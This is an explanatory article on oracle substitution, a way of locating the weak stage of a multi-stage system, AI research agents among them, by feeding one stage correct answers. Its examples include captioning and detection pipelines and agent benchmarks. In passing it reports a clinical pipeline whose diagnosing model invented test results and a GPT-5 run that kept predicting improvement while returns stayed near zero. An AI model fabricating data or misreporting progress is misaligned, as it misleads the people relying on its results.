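# Oracle substitution: finding the weak stage of an AI research system by supplying correct answers

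## How replacing one stage with a correct answer locates a bottleneck

Oracle substitution is a method for finding the weak part of a system that works in steps. An experimenter replaces the output of one step with a correct answer, runs the remaining steps as before, and measures how much the final result improves. A large improvement means that the step was limiting the system's performance. Machine learning engineers have long used the method on software that recognises faces or reads text in photographs. More recently, researchers have applied it to AI agents, which are language models that act in a loop with tools such as a code editor and a terminal. These agents can now carry out large parts of a machine learning project unaided.

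### Why a low score does not point to a stage

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a report on how the company's own researchers use agents, follows the research group Epoch AI in dividing AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the study, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. Experiments on agents usually cover only part of this process. The agent picks an idea, plans, writes code, sets parameters, runs experiments and selects a result to submit. Each of these steps is a *stage* with its own input and output, and much of the input comes from earlier stages.

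Most tests grade only the agent's final output. The resulting *end-to-end score* might be the accuracy of the model that the agent trained, or the share of attempts in which it beat a known method. When an attempt fails to beat that method, the idea may have been worthless, a good idea may have been coded with a bug, working code may have been run with badly chosen training settings, or the agent may have produced a winning model and then submitted a different one. The score can be the same in all these cases, but the fixes are very different.

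*ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark that grades agents with the evaluation scripts of published papers, illustrates how a final score can leave the weak stage unidentified. An agent running on GPT-5 beat the supplied baseline in only 1 of 15 full runs. Yet it completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average, and its one success outperformed the human reference solution on a problem from a prominent 2025 conference paper. GPT-5 is well behind the agents of late 2026, so these numbers don't indicate what current agents can do. But a success rate of 1 in 15 could equally come from an agent that rarely has a good idea or from one that rarely gets its code to work.

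Scoring the stages separately recovers some of the lost information, and the scores can differ widely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often agents finish a researcher's task without human intervention. From 1 August to 18 October, the estimate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs a finished model and returns its answers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

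A stage score cannot establish that the stage is the bottleneck, even when it is as low as the 25% here seems. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) presents the other 75% as tasks that agents fail, but that share may include tasks that an agent finished after a researcher stepped in. Scores also depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and EconoTimes reported the company's warning that a change in what researchers delegate may account for part of the rise. The same choices could distort a comparison between two kinds of task. Even an exact success rate would not measure how much a project depends on the stage. For example, bad serving code does not affect a project that needs no serving code.

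OpenAI's September figures are a little closer to a test. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. When a person gives the agent the right next move and then lets it continue, they are supplying a correct answer for one stage. However, the figures include no matching runs without human help, so they cannot show how many successes the help produced.

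### Perfecting a stage instead of removing it

Oracle substitution adds the missing comparison. An *oracle* is a source of correct output for a stage, such as a human expert, a reference solution or the hidden test score. An idea, plan, piece of code or input is *gold* if the experimenter takes it from the reference solution and treats it as correct. In an oracle substitution the experimenter replaces one stage's output with gold output, runs the remaining stages unchanged, and compares the end-to-end score with the baseline, the score of the untouched system. The rise is the stage's *headroom*:

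Hᵢ = Sᵢ − S₀

Here S₀ is the baseline score and Sᵢ is the score when stage *i*'s output is replaced with a gold answer. If an agent beats the known method in 12% of attempts on its own and 20% when given a gold plan, planning has a headroom of 8 percentage points. Better planning could raise the success rate by roughly that much at most if the rest of the system stays the same.

Machine learning papers more often report an ablation, in which the experimenter removes a component and records how far the score falls. In *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, a Stanford lecture, Andrew Ng says that plugging in correct answers explains the gap between present and perfect performance, while an ablation explains the gap between a much poorer baseline and present performance. He illustrates ablation with a spam filter that had climbed from 94% to 99.9% as its builder added features. When the builder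 removes the features one after another, the biggest drop, from 98.9% to 95%, comes with the features that parse the text of the email. Those features therefore account for most of the past improvement, but the ablation doesn't show where the next improvement might come from.

Ablation and oracle substitution can rank the same stage at opposite ends. Removing the step that launches an agent's training runs leaves the system with no result, but making that step perfect may not change the score, because launches hardly ever failed. An engineer who had only the ablation result might well assign someone to improve the step.

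### Three ways to arrange the substitutions

When a system has several stages, the experimenter has to choose which combinations to correct. The simplest design corrects one stage at a time and restores the system's own output before moving to the next. Each stage's headroom is then the gain from correcting that stage alone.

*Ceiling analysis* is cumulative. The experimenter replaces the first stage's output with correct answers, then does the same for the first and second stages together, and so on down the pipeline, recording how much the score rises each time. The rises add up to the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, which is convenient for dividing up a budget. But the size of each rise depends on which stages were already replaced. Shapley values, a tool from game theory, remove this dependence by averaging each stage's rise over every order in which the stages could be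 replaced.

In the all-but-one design, correct answers replace the output of every stage except the one under study. That stage receives correct inputs and the stages after it make no errors, so any remaining shortfall in the score comes from that stage. All three designs need only about as many test conditions as there are stages. Testing every combination of correct answers and system outputs across *n* stages takes 2ⁿ conditions, which is 8 for three stages and 128 for seven.

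Ng's standard teaching example of ceiling analysis is a program that reads text in photographs. Text detection finds the regions that contain writing, character segmentation cuts those regions into single characters, and character recognition identifies each one. At the start, the whole program gets 72% of the characters in the test photos right. The engineer first marks by hand where the text is in every test photo and feeds those marks to the segmentation stage in place of the detector's output, then also supplies the correct cuts between characters, and finally the correct characters.

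| Gold stages | Characters correct | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | |
| Text detection | 89% | 17 points |
| Text detection and segmentation | 90% | 1 point |
| All three | 100% | 10 points |

Character segmentation is not worth improving, because even a perfect segmenter working on perfectly located text adds only one point. Perfect detection adds the most, 17 points, but the analysis can't measure how hard those points are to gain, so it doesn't establish that detection is the best stage to work on. The final 10 points come from supplying the correct characters and need no experiment, since the program's output is then correct by definition.

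Ng's lecture slides apply the same procedure to a made-up face recognition system with 85% accuracy. Perfect background removal raises accuracy to 85.1%, and adding perfect face detection raises it to 91%. Ng included the background stage because he knew of a computer vision team in which two engineers spent about 18 months improving background removal and found that the improvement made little difference to the application.

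The procedure also works on single mistakes. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018) describes a two-stage program that first finds a cat in a picture and crops it out, then decides whether the cat is Siamese. When the crop is poor but a skilled person could still recognise the breed from it, it is unclear which stage caused a mistake. Ng's rule is to draw the correct box by hand and rerun the classifier. If the answer is still wrong, the mistake is assigned to the classifier, and if the answer is now right, it is assigned to the detector. Doing this for a hundred mistakes and counting how many are assigned to each stage shows where the errors come from. *Improve agentic performance with evals and error analysis part 2* recommends starting more informally, by reading through an agent's logs and marking the steps that a person would have done better. This can identify bad steps, but a rerun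 is needed to show that a better step would have changed the outcome.

Tsunokake, Koreeda and colleagues (2026), in *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?*, applied the cumulative design to language models. They took ten customer questions about a Hitachi software product, all too hard for the service desk, and divided the work of answering into recalling the relevant facts, reasoning from them to a conclusion, and composing the answer. One model does all three, so the experimenters could not replace one program's output before it reached the next. Instead, they supplied correct material in the prompt. They started with none, then added the relevant passages from the product's manuals, and then added the conclusion.

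Tsunokake and colleagues also trained a model further on the manuals. Without help, the trained model scored as high as the original model had with the gold facts supplied, so the substitution had roughly predicted the gain from fixing poor recall. Even so, the trained model got only 39% of its answers right. Supplying gold conclusions raised the score considerably, and a second model, GPT-4o, passed 90% with them. That last result may be inflated, because they wrote the gold conclusions from the same checklists that the automatic grader used, so a model could score well by copying them. The test also had only ten questions.

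### A two-stage research project in numbers

In interviews for OpenAI's November report, the company's researchers criticised their agents' research judgment, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Even if they are right, improving the agents' ideas may not be the best next repair, as a small invented example shows.

Take a research agent with two stages, ideas and implementation. It has a good idea with probability 0.3 and implements an idea correctly with probability 0.1. The two are independent, and a project succeeds only if both go right. The baseline is therefore 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. Out of 100 projects, on average:

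- 3 have a good idea and correct code, and succeed;
- 7 have a bad idea and correct code;
- 27 have a good idea and faulty code;
- 63 have a bad idea and faulty code.

Supplying a correct idea makes only 7 more projects succeed, the ones whose code would have worked anyway, while supplying correct code does so for the 27 that already had a good idea.

| Gold stages | Success rate | Gain over baseline |
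|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | |
| Idea | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Code | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Idea and code | 1.00 | 0.97 |

So the headroom of the idea stage is 0.07, although 70% of the agent's ideas are bad. Fixing the ideas gains little because the broken implementation stage would still fail on most of them. Someone who saw only the 0.07 might wrongly conclude that the ideas are nearly fine.

Dividing the scores instead of subtracting them avoids this problem. The baseline divided by the score with a gold idea is 0.03 / 0.10 = 0.3, the probability of a good idea. The baseline divided by the score with gold code is 0.03 / 0.30 = 0.1, the probability of correct code. This works because the reliabilities of independent stages multiply. If *p* is the reliability of the ideas and *q* is that of the code, the baseline is *pq* and the score with a gold idea is *q*, so *q* cancels. Subtracting gives a headroom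 of *q* − *pq* = *q*(1 − *p*), which still depends on *q*. The less reliable of two independent stages always has the larger headroom, but its size doesn't measure how unreliable a stage is.

If each character in Ng's photo program also passed or failed the three stages independently, the same division would give reliabilities of about 0.81 for detection (72/89), 0.99 for segmentation (89/90) and 0.90 for recognition. Perfect recognition alone would then raise the program's accuracy from 72% to 80%, a gain of 8 points. The gain in the cumulative table is 10 points because the other two stages are already perfect when recognition is replaced.

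The last row of the agent's table is a *joint substitution*, which replaces two or more stages with their oracles at once. The separate gains come to 0.07 + 0.27 = 0.34, and the joint gain is 0.97. The difference between the joint gain and the sum of the separate gains is the *interaction*:

interaction = (S₁₂ − S₀) − (H₁ + H₂) = 0.97 − 0.34 = 0.63

S₁₂ stands for the score with both stages gold. The 0.63 equals (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), the probability that both stages fail, and corresponds to the 63 projects in the list above that fixing only one stage would not save. A team that tests its stages only one at a time would find that the gains add up to about a third of the shortfall, and would not be able to explain the rest.

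In this case, the gain that a ceiling analysis attributes to each stage depends heavily on the order in which the stages are replaced. Supplying correct ideas first adds 0.07, and then supplying correct code adds 0.90. In the reverse order, code adds 0.27 and ideas add 0.70.

A stage's headroom can also change when the stage itself stays the same. Suppose a new model implements ideas correctly 80% of the time, but its ideas are no better than before. The baseline rises to 0.24 and a gold idea now gives 0.80, so the headroom of the idea stage has risen from 0.07 to 0.56. Gold code would now add only 0.06. The bottleneck has moved from implementation to ideas, even though the quality of the ideas hasn't changed. Headroom measured on last year's agent therefore does not carry over to this year's, even for a stage in which the two agents are equally good.

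Ratios need a baseline that is reliably above zero. At a true success rate of 0.03, a batch of 15 runs, the number used in *ResearchGym*, would contain no successes 63% of the time. Even 100 runs would contain none about one time in twenty, and the estimated reliability of both stages would then be zero. The difference works somewhat better, but with 100 runs on each side, a true gain of 0.07 is only about two standard errors, which is hard to distinguish from luck. Ratios also can't be read as reliabilities when the score is something other than a success rate, such as a trained model's error.

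### What the method takes for granted

The arithmetic assumes that the work divides into stages. Ng requires components that run in a fixed order, with later ones depending only on the outputs of earlier ones. Ng's photo program meets that condition by design. An agent may break it by going back and dropping its idea after an experiment fails, and the experimenter then has to decide whether it may drop the gold idea too. The division into stages can also be wrong. Ng imagines a self-driving car whose software detects cars, detects pedestrians and plans a path, each about as well as a person could from the same inputs, while the car as a whole still drives worse than a person. The software has no stage that detects lane markings, which the planner needs, so perfecting the existing detectors would not help.

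The oracle's answer also has to be correct. People can easily draw a box around a cat, and Ng notes that many of these procedures work best on tasks that people can already do. Research ideas have no answer key. An experimenter can usually supply only an idea that is known to have worked, from a published paper or a winning competition entry, and other ideas might have worked as well or better. If the supplied output contains an error, the measured headroom shrinks and the experimenter blames later stages for failures they didn't cause.

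Finally, the later stages must be able to use the correct answer they receive. A classifier trained on inaccurate crops may do no better on perfect ones, and an agent given a human expert's plan still has to understand it. A small headroom can therefore mean either that the stage was already good or that the later stages could not turn a better input into a better result. In the two-stage example, a further run with the agent's own ideas and gold code shows which explanation is right. The success rate is 0.30, and because the code is correct, the missing 0.70 is due to the ideas.

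## An image-captioning system repaired by crowdworkers

Computer vision researchers were using people as oracles well before language-model agents existed. In *Finding the Weakest Link in Person Detectors*, Parikh and Zitnick (2011) had crowdworkers take over single steps of a program that finds people in photographs. When workers identified the body parts, the program's average precision, a detection score between 0 and 1, rose by up to 0.24. Having workers judge how the parts fitted together brought no consistent gain. Parikh and Zitnick add in *Human-Debugging of Machines* that workers should see only the information the replaced component receives, because otherwise they would also be doing the work of other stages.

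*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to a system that writes captions for photographs. Fang, Deng and colleagues had built the system at Microsoft Research (*From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back*, 2014), and it was already in practical use. Nushi and colleagues corrected each component separately and then all of them together.

### The components and their repairs

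The system has three components. The visual detector takes a vocabulary of 1,000 common words and lists those that probably apply to the photo, each with a score. The language model turns these words into 500 likely captions without access to the photo. The caption reranker then scores the captions, partly by how well they match the photo, and outputs the best one.

Nushi and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to repair each component's output:

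- **Visual detector:** Workers saw the photo and the detected nouns, removed wrong objects and added missing ones. A second task did the same for verbs, which stand for activities.
- **Language model:** Workers saw captions without the photo. They marked those that made no sense in the real world, such as a cat playing a video game, and those that were not fluent.
- **Caption reranker:** Workers saw the photo with the reranker's ten best captions in random order and picked up to three that fitted best.

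Three workers did each detector and language-model task, and five did each reranking task. The experimenters then put the corrected output back into the system. After a detector repair, the language model received the corrected word list, with scores based on how many workers had agreed, and the remaining components ran as usual. After a language-model repair, the reranker chose from the captions that workers had not rejected. After a reranker repair, the workers' favourite caption became the system's output. To repair all the components together, the experimenters worked through the pipeline in order. The language model wrote new captions from the corrected words, and workers then filtered and reranked those captions.

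The test used 1,000 random photos from COCO, a collection with five human-written captions for every photo. Before and after the repairs, five workers rated each of the system's captions for accuracy, detail, language and common sense, and gave it an overall mark from 1 to 5. The experimenters deliberately didn't tell the workers how to weigh these qualities in the overall mark. A caption counted as satisfactory if most of its raters gave it a 4 or 5. All the repairs and ratings together cost at most $1,850.

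### The reranker came out ahead

| Repaired components | Satisfactory captions | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 | 3% |
| Caption reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 | 50% |

Nushi and colleagues report the relative gains, which are percentages of the starting value of 57.8%. The headroom is the column in points.

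In the experiment, improving the reranker helped more than improving the detector, the opposite of what the system's designers had assumed. People from the same marketplace both picked the captions and rated them, which may have favoured the reranker repair. But the repairs rank in the same order on CIDEr, an automatic score that compares a caption with the human-written ones. CIDEr rose from 0.974 to 1.087 with the reranker repaired, to 1.045 with the detector repaired and to 0.98 with the language model repaired.

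The reranker could have large headroom without making the most mistakes, because it is the last component. Nothing after it can spoil a correction, and repairing it can also make up for earlier errors. For example, if the detector lists an object that isn't there, workers can still pick a caption that leaves the object out. But they could choose only among ten captions, and for 19.2% of the photos most workers found none that fitted. Repairing the reranker alone could therefore satisfy raters on roughly 80.8% of the photos at most. The figure for all repairs together was 86.9%, so the earlier repairs must have produced good captions for some photos that previously had none.

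The small gain for the language model has a different explanation. Workers rejected a quarter of the captions that the system would otherwise have output, but most captions with language mistakes also had other faults. The repair could also only delete captions, whereas a perfect language model would write good ones that the existing model missed. For one photo, "horse" was on both the original and the corrected word list, but the scene was so unusual that the model wrote no caption describing it, and deleting captions couldn't fix that. The 1.5 points therefore measure how much filtering the language model's output could improve the results, and a real language-model oracle might have gained far more.

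The separate gains add up to 27.5 points, so the interaction is 1.6 points, much smaller than in the invented two-stage project, where most failures needed both repairs. Here some captions probably needed two repairs, which raises the interaction, while for others either of two repairs was enough, which lowers it. The sign of the interaction also depends on the metric, since on CIDEr the separate gains add up to 0.19 and the joint gain is only 0.13, which makes the interaction negative.

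### Why blame is hard to assign

Nushi and colleagues describe the components as *entangled*, meaning they influence one another so much that an experimenter often can't trace a bad caption to one of them. One of the system's captions mentions a blender that isn't in the photo. The detector had listed "blender" with a score of only 0.57. The language model wrote an implausible sentence around the word, and the reranker chose that sentence despite the low score. A better output from any of the three would probably have kept the blender out of the caption. Ng's rule for single mistakes, which corrects the earlier component and reruns the later ones, would attribute the error to the detector because it comes first.

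Correcting a component can also make the final result worse, which Nushi and colleagues call *non-monotonic error*. For a photo of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector's list wrongly included "computer". Correcting the list made the caption worse, because the language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses and wrote about a person instead.

The verb repairs suggest that this was more than an isolated case. Correcting only the verbs lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. Correcting only the nouns raised it to 69.1%, but correcting both raised it to just 68.0%. These differences of 7 and 11 photos in 1,000 could be chance. However, the ratings of individual qualities fit Nushi and colleagues' explanation that the language model often couldn't build a sensible sentence around the correct verb. With corrected verbs, the captions became very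 slightly more accurate and detailed, but less fluent and less plausible. One such caption was "A woman holding an office".

Fang and colleagues trained the system in a way that makes such failures likely. The language model learned to write captions from the words the detector found, including false detections. They then tuned the reranker on the language model's captions. Both components had therefore adapted to the usual mistakes of earlier ones, and a word list corrected by people was unlike the input the language model had learned to handle.

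A different experiment on COCO supports the designers' original view. In *Oracle Performance for Visual Captioning*, Yao, Ballas and colleagues (2015) trained a new language model on correct words instead of giving correct words to an existing one. With perfect information on fewer than 100 common words each for objects, actions and attributes, this model already scored about as well as the best captioning systems of the time. Yao and colleagues concluded that the visual step needed more work. Their estimate tends to overstate the benefit of better vision, because the correct words came from the same human captions that were used for scoring. The two studies also aren't directly comparable, because Nushi and colleagues measured what better detection would add to an existing system, while Yao and colleagues estimated what it could add if someone rebuilt the language model around it.

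### Improvements that fail even after retraining

Retraining the later components doesn't always solve the problem. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) study systems in which an upstream model passes its output to a downstream model. They define a *self-defeating improvement* as a change that improves the upstream model's performance on its own test but worsens the downstream model's performance on its test, even after the experimenter retrains the downstream model on the new inputs.

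To explain how this can happen, they take the downstream model's error in excess of the lowest error possible and split it into three parts:

excess error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

The *upstream error* is the error that would remain even with the best possible downstream model, because the upstream output lacks some of the necessary information. The *approximation error* arises because the downstream model comes from a limited family, such as classifiers with straight-line boundaries, and that family may not include the best possible model. The *estimation error* arises because training on limited data may not find the best model in the family. If an upstream change makes the downstream result worse, at least one of these three errors must have grown.

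Wu and colleagues illustrate the approximation error with an upstream model that predicts the positions of points on a plane and a downstream model that separates red points from green ones with a straight line. The original predictions are inaccurate but easy to separate. The improved predictions are closer to the true positions, where the boundary between the colours is curved, so a straight line separates them less well.

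Four points on a line are enough to reproduce the effect. Say their true positions are 1 (red), 2 (green), 3 (green) and 4 (red), and the downstream model must separate the colours with a single cut-off. The original upstream model places the first three points correctly but puts the last at 0, so a cut-off at 1.5 separates the colours perfectly. An improved upstream model places all four points correctly, but now every cut-off gets at least one point wrong, so retraining the downstream model can't help.

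A more flexible downstream model could use two cut-offs, but it would need enough training examples to find both. Estimation error arises when it has too few. In another of Wu and colleagues' illustrations, the downstream model can draw curved boundaries but has only six training examples. These are enough for it to find the simple boundary that suits the original predictions, but not the more complex one that the improved predictions need.

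Their main experiment used a system of the kind found in self-driving cars. One model compares images from two side-by-side cameras and estimates each pixel's disparity, which is how far it shifts between the images. The pixel's distance can be calculated from this shift. Two downstream detectors use the disparity estimates to locate cars and pedestrians. Wu and colleagues improved the disparity model by training it to minimise disparity error rather than distance error, then retrained the detectors. The table gives average precision on a scale of 0 to 100 for one type of detector.

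| Source of disparity | Disparity error | Cars | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.28 | 39.9 | 34.4 |
| Improved model | 1.21 | 38.8 | 27.6 |
| Correct values | 0 | 68.1 | 55.2 |

The improved model made both detectors worse. With a second type of detector, the car score again fell by about one point, while the pedestrian score on this measure hardly changed.

The car result probably reflects a larger upstream error, because the improved model was less accurate beyond 20 metres, where most of the cars were, though it was more accurate at closer range. The pedestrian result has a different cause, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, for whom the disparity estimates had improved. The detector's training data also included distant pedestrians, and noisier estimates of their shapes probably made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When Wu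 and colleagues trained the detector only on nearby pedestrians, the improved disparity model raised its score from 30.5 to 34.2. The better estimates were therefore useful, although they had not helped the detector in the main experiment. The new score was still no better than the original system's 34.4.

The last row of the table shows that a large gain from correct values doesn't guarantee that a partial improvement will help. Correct disparity values raised the car score by 28 points, while a small step towards them lowered it by one. Nushi and colleagues suggest checking for this in advance by putting only some of the human corrections into the system and measuring how much an imperfect repair would gain.

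Replacing a component with a less accurate one can also improve the whole system. In *Human-Machine CRFs for Identifying Bottlenecks in Holistic Scene Understanding* (2014), Mottaghi, Fidler and colleagues had people label small segments of photos in place of a program, then retrained the rest of the system. People who saw only the isolated segments were less accurate than the program, at 72.2% against 77.4%, but their labels raised the whole system's accuracy from 77.2% to 82.3%. The program tended to confuse things that occur side by side, such as birds and grass, while people confused things that look alike, such as cars and boats. The rest of the system could apparently correct the human mistakes more easily.

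Language models can also combine badly. Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, divided the diagnosis of abdominal pain into ordering tests, interpreting the results and naming the disease, and chose the best of eight models for each task. This combination diagnosed 67.7% of test cases correctly, compared with 75.6% for the best single model and 77.4% for the best of the other combinations. In 14% of all cases, the test-ordering model stopped too early and the diagnosing model then invented test results. But Bedi and colleagues had chosen the test-ordering model for covering many recommended kinds of test with few orders, which did not correlate with correct diagnosis, so the model may not have been better at what the diagnosis required.

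*AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation* (2025) reports a similar result in optical chip design, where using the best model for each step did not raise the end-to-end success rate. Such results are a problem for methods that choose a model for each component separately. The analysis in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025), for instance, assumes that a better model in one component never harms the others.

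### Reading a zero or negative gain

*Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) reports a case in which replacing a poor component brought no clear gain. The system is an investment agent that contains no language model and trades in a simulated market. One component infers whether the market is rising, stagnating or in crisis, a second generates scenarios of future returns, and a third chooses the investments. The first component was bad at recognising crises, but replacing its output with the true market state changed the agent's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, by only 0.041 ± 0.153.

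The scenario generator was discarding most of the information. Even when it received the true state, its scenarios reproduced only 29% of the real difference in average returns between rising markets and crises. In further runs that also supplied the true state, Alzahrani replaced the generator's scenarios with ones drawn from past periods in the same state, and the Sharpe ratio rose from 0.47 to 1.14. Alzahrani therefore counts the generator as a bottleneck but records the value of better market recognition as "unresolved", because the generator could have masked it. The study does not include the run needed to settle the question, which would combine the first component's own output with the historical scenarios.

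A negative gain is a good reason not to build that repair into the current system, but it doesn't show that the component's original output was better. If the loss is too large to be due to chance, the next step is to retrain or adapt the later components. If the loss then disappears, those components had probably adapted to the old mistakes. If it remains, the cause may be a downstream model that is too simple or has too little data, as in Wu and colleagues' illustrations. A partial repair may also have improved the component in a way that the later ones don't need. Some research agents also score lower when they receive a gold solution. Retraining research agents is often impractical, but an experimenter can still correct a later stage at the same time as the earlier one.

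Nushi and colleagues' results don show whether correcting the verbs helped when combined with the other repairs. Their joint repair, which includes the corrected verbs, reaches 86.9%, but they report no run with every repair except the verbs. The corrected verbs may have helped once workers were also filtering and choosing the captions, or the system might have scored higher without them.

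## Giving agents a winning idea or a full solution: MLRC-Bench and InnovatorBench

The first stage of a research project is coming up with an idea, and in 2025 two groups did this stage for the agent. In *MLRC-BENCH*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) gave an agent ideas from strong competition entries and published papers. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a description of the whole reference solution in *InnovatorBench*. The agent's average score fell in both experiments.

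### Human ideas in seven research competitions

Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark from seven competitions that research conferences ran between 2022 and 2024. They chose problems that call for a new method and not just for tuning an old one. The agent receives a description of the problem, a simple baseline that already works, and the code for training and evaluation, and it may edit only the method. The score is the share of the distance from the baseline to the best human entry that the agent covers:

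score = 100 × (agent − baseline) / (top human − baseline)

The baseline therefore scores 0 and the top human entry scores 100. A negative score means the agent's code performed worse than the code it started with.

The experiment tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in three conditions. In the first, the agent worked from its own ideas. In the second, it received ideas from a separate agent, built on OpenAI's o1 model, that arranges earlier papers into chains of development and proposes a next step. In the third, it received human ideas from state-of-the-art papers and top competitors' reports. Each attempt was limited to 50 steps and five hours, or twice that for rainfall prediction, and the table shows the best of eight attempts.

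| Competition | Own ideas | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating actions in videos | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Merging specialised language models into one | 2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Learning to classify images from a few examples | −4.9 | −4.9 | −4.9 |
| Recommending a shopper's next product | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Predicting rainfall from satellite images | 47.5 | 39.4 | 12.3 |
| Making a model forget part of its training data | −18.0 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
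| Recovering hidden triggers from sabotaged code models | 10.4 | 4.0 | 8.8 |
| Average | 5.4 | 7.1 | 3.5 |

The measured headroom of the idea stage is −1.9 points, with a standard error of about 6.6, so seven competitions are too few to tell whether human ideas help or hurt. Human ideas raised the score in three competitions, lowered it in three and made no difference in one. The score fell by 35 points on rainfall and rose by 25 on forgetting, while no other competition moved by more than 3. Leaving out rainfall reverses the order of the averages, to −1.6 with the agent's own ideas and 2.1 with human ones. The ranking also depends on the scale. By plain percentage improvement over the baseline, the agent's own ideas come first at 20.6%, followed by the AI ideas at 14.5% and the human ideas at 11.4%.

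Reporting the best of eight attempts adds another problem, because it rewards variety. The best of eight draws from a normal distribution averages about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose an agent's own ideas score 10 points on average with a standard deviation of 20, and a human idea raises the average to 15 but makes the attempts more alike, with a standard deviation of 10. The average best-of-eight score then falls from about 38 to about 29, even though the typical attempt has improved.

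In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if it covered at least 5% of the distance to the top human entry. Human ideas clearly increased the chance of at least one success in several attempts, which is compatible with the lower average. By the same threshold, the best attempts in the table succeed in two competitions with the agent's own ideas and in three with human ideas. The forgetting competition becomes a success with human ideas, and the rainfall competition remains one even though its score falls by three quarters.

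Zhang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o did so well on its own on the rainfall task because similar solutions, which are variants of the common image-processing network U-Net, are easy to find online. A model can write such a network more or less from memory, but it has to build an unfamiliar human idea from a description. The researchers did not test this explanation, but they did find that debugging was weak in the same setup. The model gemini-exp-1206, which had the benchmark's best average score (9.3), fixed only 17.2% of the errors it met when running its code.

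### Twenty tasks with the solution attached

Wu and colleagues took 20 tasks from 14 papers about language models. They removed each paper's main contribution from its code and asked the agent to do better than the paper. In some tasks the agent builds, filters or augments a training dataset. In others it designs a loss function (the quantity that training minimises) or a reward function for reinforcement learning. In the rest it builds a scaffold, the program around a language model that sets its prompts and tools. Time limits range from 5 to 48 hours, and the agent can submit up to four times. The baseline scores about 0 and the paper's solution about 80.

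Each task has a hint, which was turned off in the main evaluation. Wu and colleagues describe the hint as the ground-truth solution and estimate that an experienced researcher who followed it would get about 80% of the score. In the hint experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 opened the hint immediately after reading the task.

| Domain | Tasks | Score without hint | Score with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
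| Data construction | 4 | 25.47 | 15.21 |
| Data filtering | 3 | 30.89 | 16.87 |
| Data augmentation | 5 | 22.73 | 1.00 |
| Loss design | 3 | 12.98 | 22.65 |
| Reward design | 2 | 11.56 | 15.06 |
| Scaffold construction | 3 | 36.63 | 21.04 |
| Weighted average | 20 | 24.01 | 13.88 |

The score fell on nine tasks, rose on six and was zero with and without help on five. Two tasks account for about two thirds of the net fall. In one, the agent had to pick 800 maths problems out of 10,000 as training data, and its score dropped from 81.37 to 29.49. In the other, it had to create training data about how people's mental states change over time, and its score dropped from 86.34 to 5.00. Without these two tasks, the average falls only from 17.4 to 13.5. On both, the agent had already matched or beaten the paper's solution without help, so a description of that solution was of little use.

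The gains are just as concentrated. Most of the improvement in loss design comes from one task, a change to a reinforcement learning algorithm, where the score rose from 4.50 to 29.37. In reward design, one of the two tasks scored zero with and without the hint, so the whole gain comes from the other.

### How a correct hint can lower the score

Wu and colleagues attribute the losses on the data tasks to the agent's limited coding ability. Without the hint, the agent chose a simple method it could build, whereas the hint led it to try replicating a better method, and small errors in its training and inference scripts ruined the result. They argue that finding the method is the hard part of loss and reward design, so the hint there saved the agent a search it would probably have failed.

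The invented two-stage project could not produce a loss of this kind, because its code was equally reliable whatever the idea. Suppose instead that reliability depends on the idea. If the agent can build its own method with probability *p* and a working version scores *v*, its expected score is *pv*, counting a failed build as zero. Switching to the gold method, with probability *p*\* and value *v*\*, pays off only if

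*p*\**v*\* > *pv*

Suppose a simple method scores 30 when it works and works 80% of the time, while a reference method scores 80 but works only 15% of the time. Switching to the reference method would lower the agent's expected score from 24 to 12. To break even, the agent would have to build the reference method successfully 30% of the time.

An agent could avoid the loss by building the simple method first and keeping it as a fallback. If the two builds succeed or fail independently, its expected score is 0.15 × 80 + 0.85 × 24 = 32.4, which is better than either method alone. The agent in *InnovatorBench* could have done this, since it had four submissions. On this account, a correct hint hurts only when the agent fails to build the better method and has not kept a working alternative.

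*Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a system that works in roughly the safer order. One agent writes code for data science competitions and can ask a second agent for ideas. The first agent rarely asks during its first dozen steps, while it is getting a basic solution to work, and asks much more often once it has submitted one. The pair significantly outperformed agents that only implemented solutions, but the system did not use gold ideas, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of when the ideas were given.

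A run in *ResearchGym* shows the failure in detail. GPT-5 had to improve how a reinforcement learning agent reuses past experience, and it received a hint that the solution was a diffusion model, a type of generative model, that produces artificial experience. GPT-5's plan described the method accurately, but its generator never produced any data. Returns stayed near zero while GPT-5 kept predicting that they would improve. The run ended with about 2% of the reference solution's score, while three runs without the hint averaged 14%.

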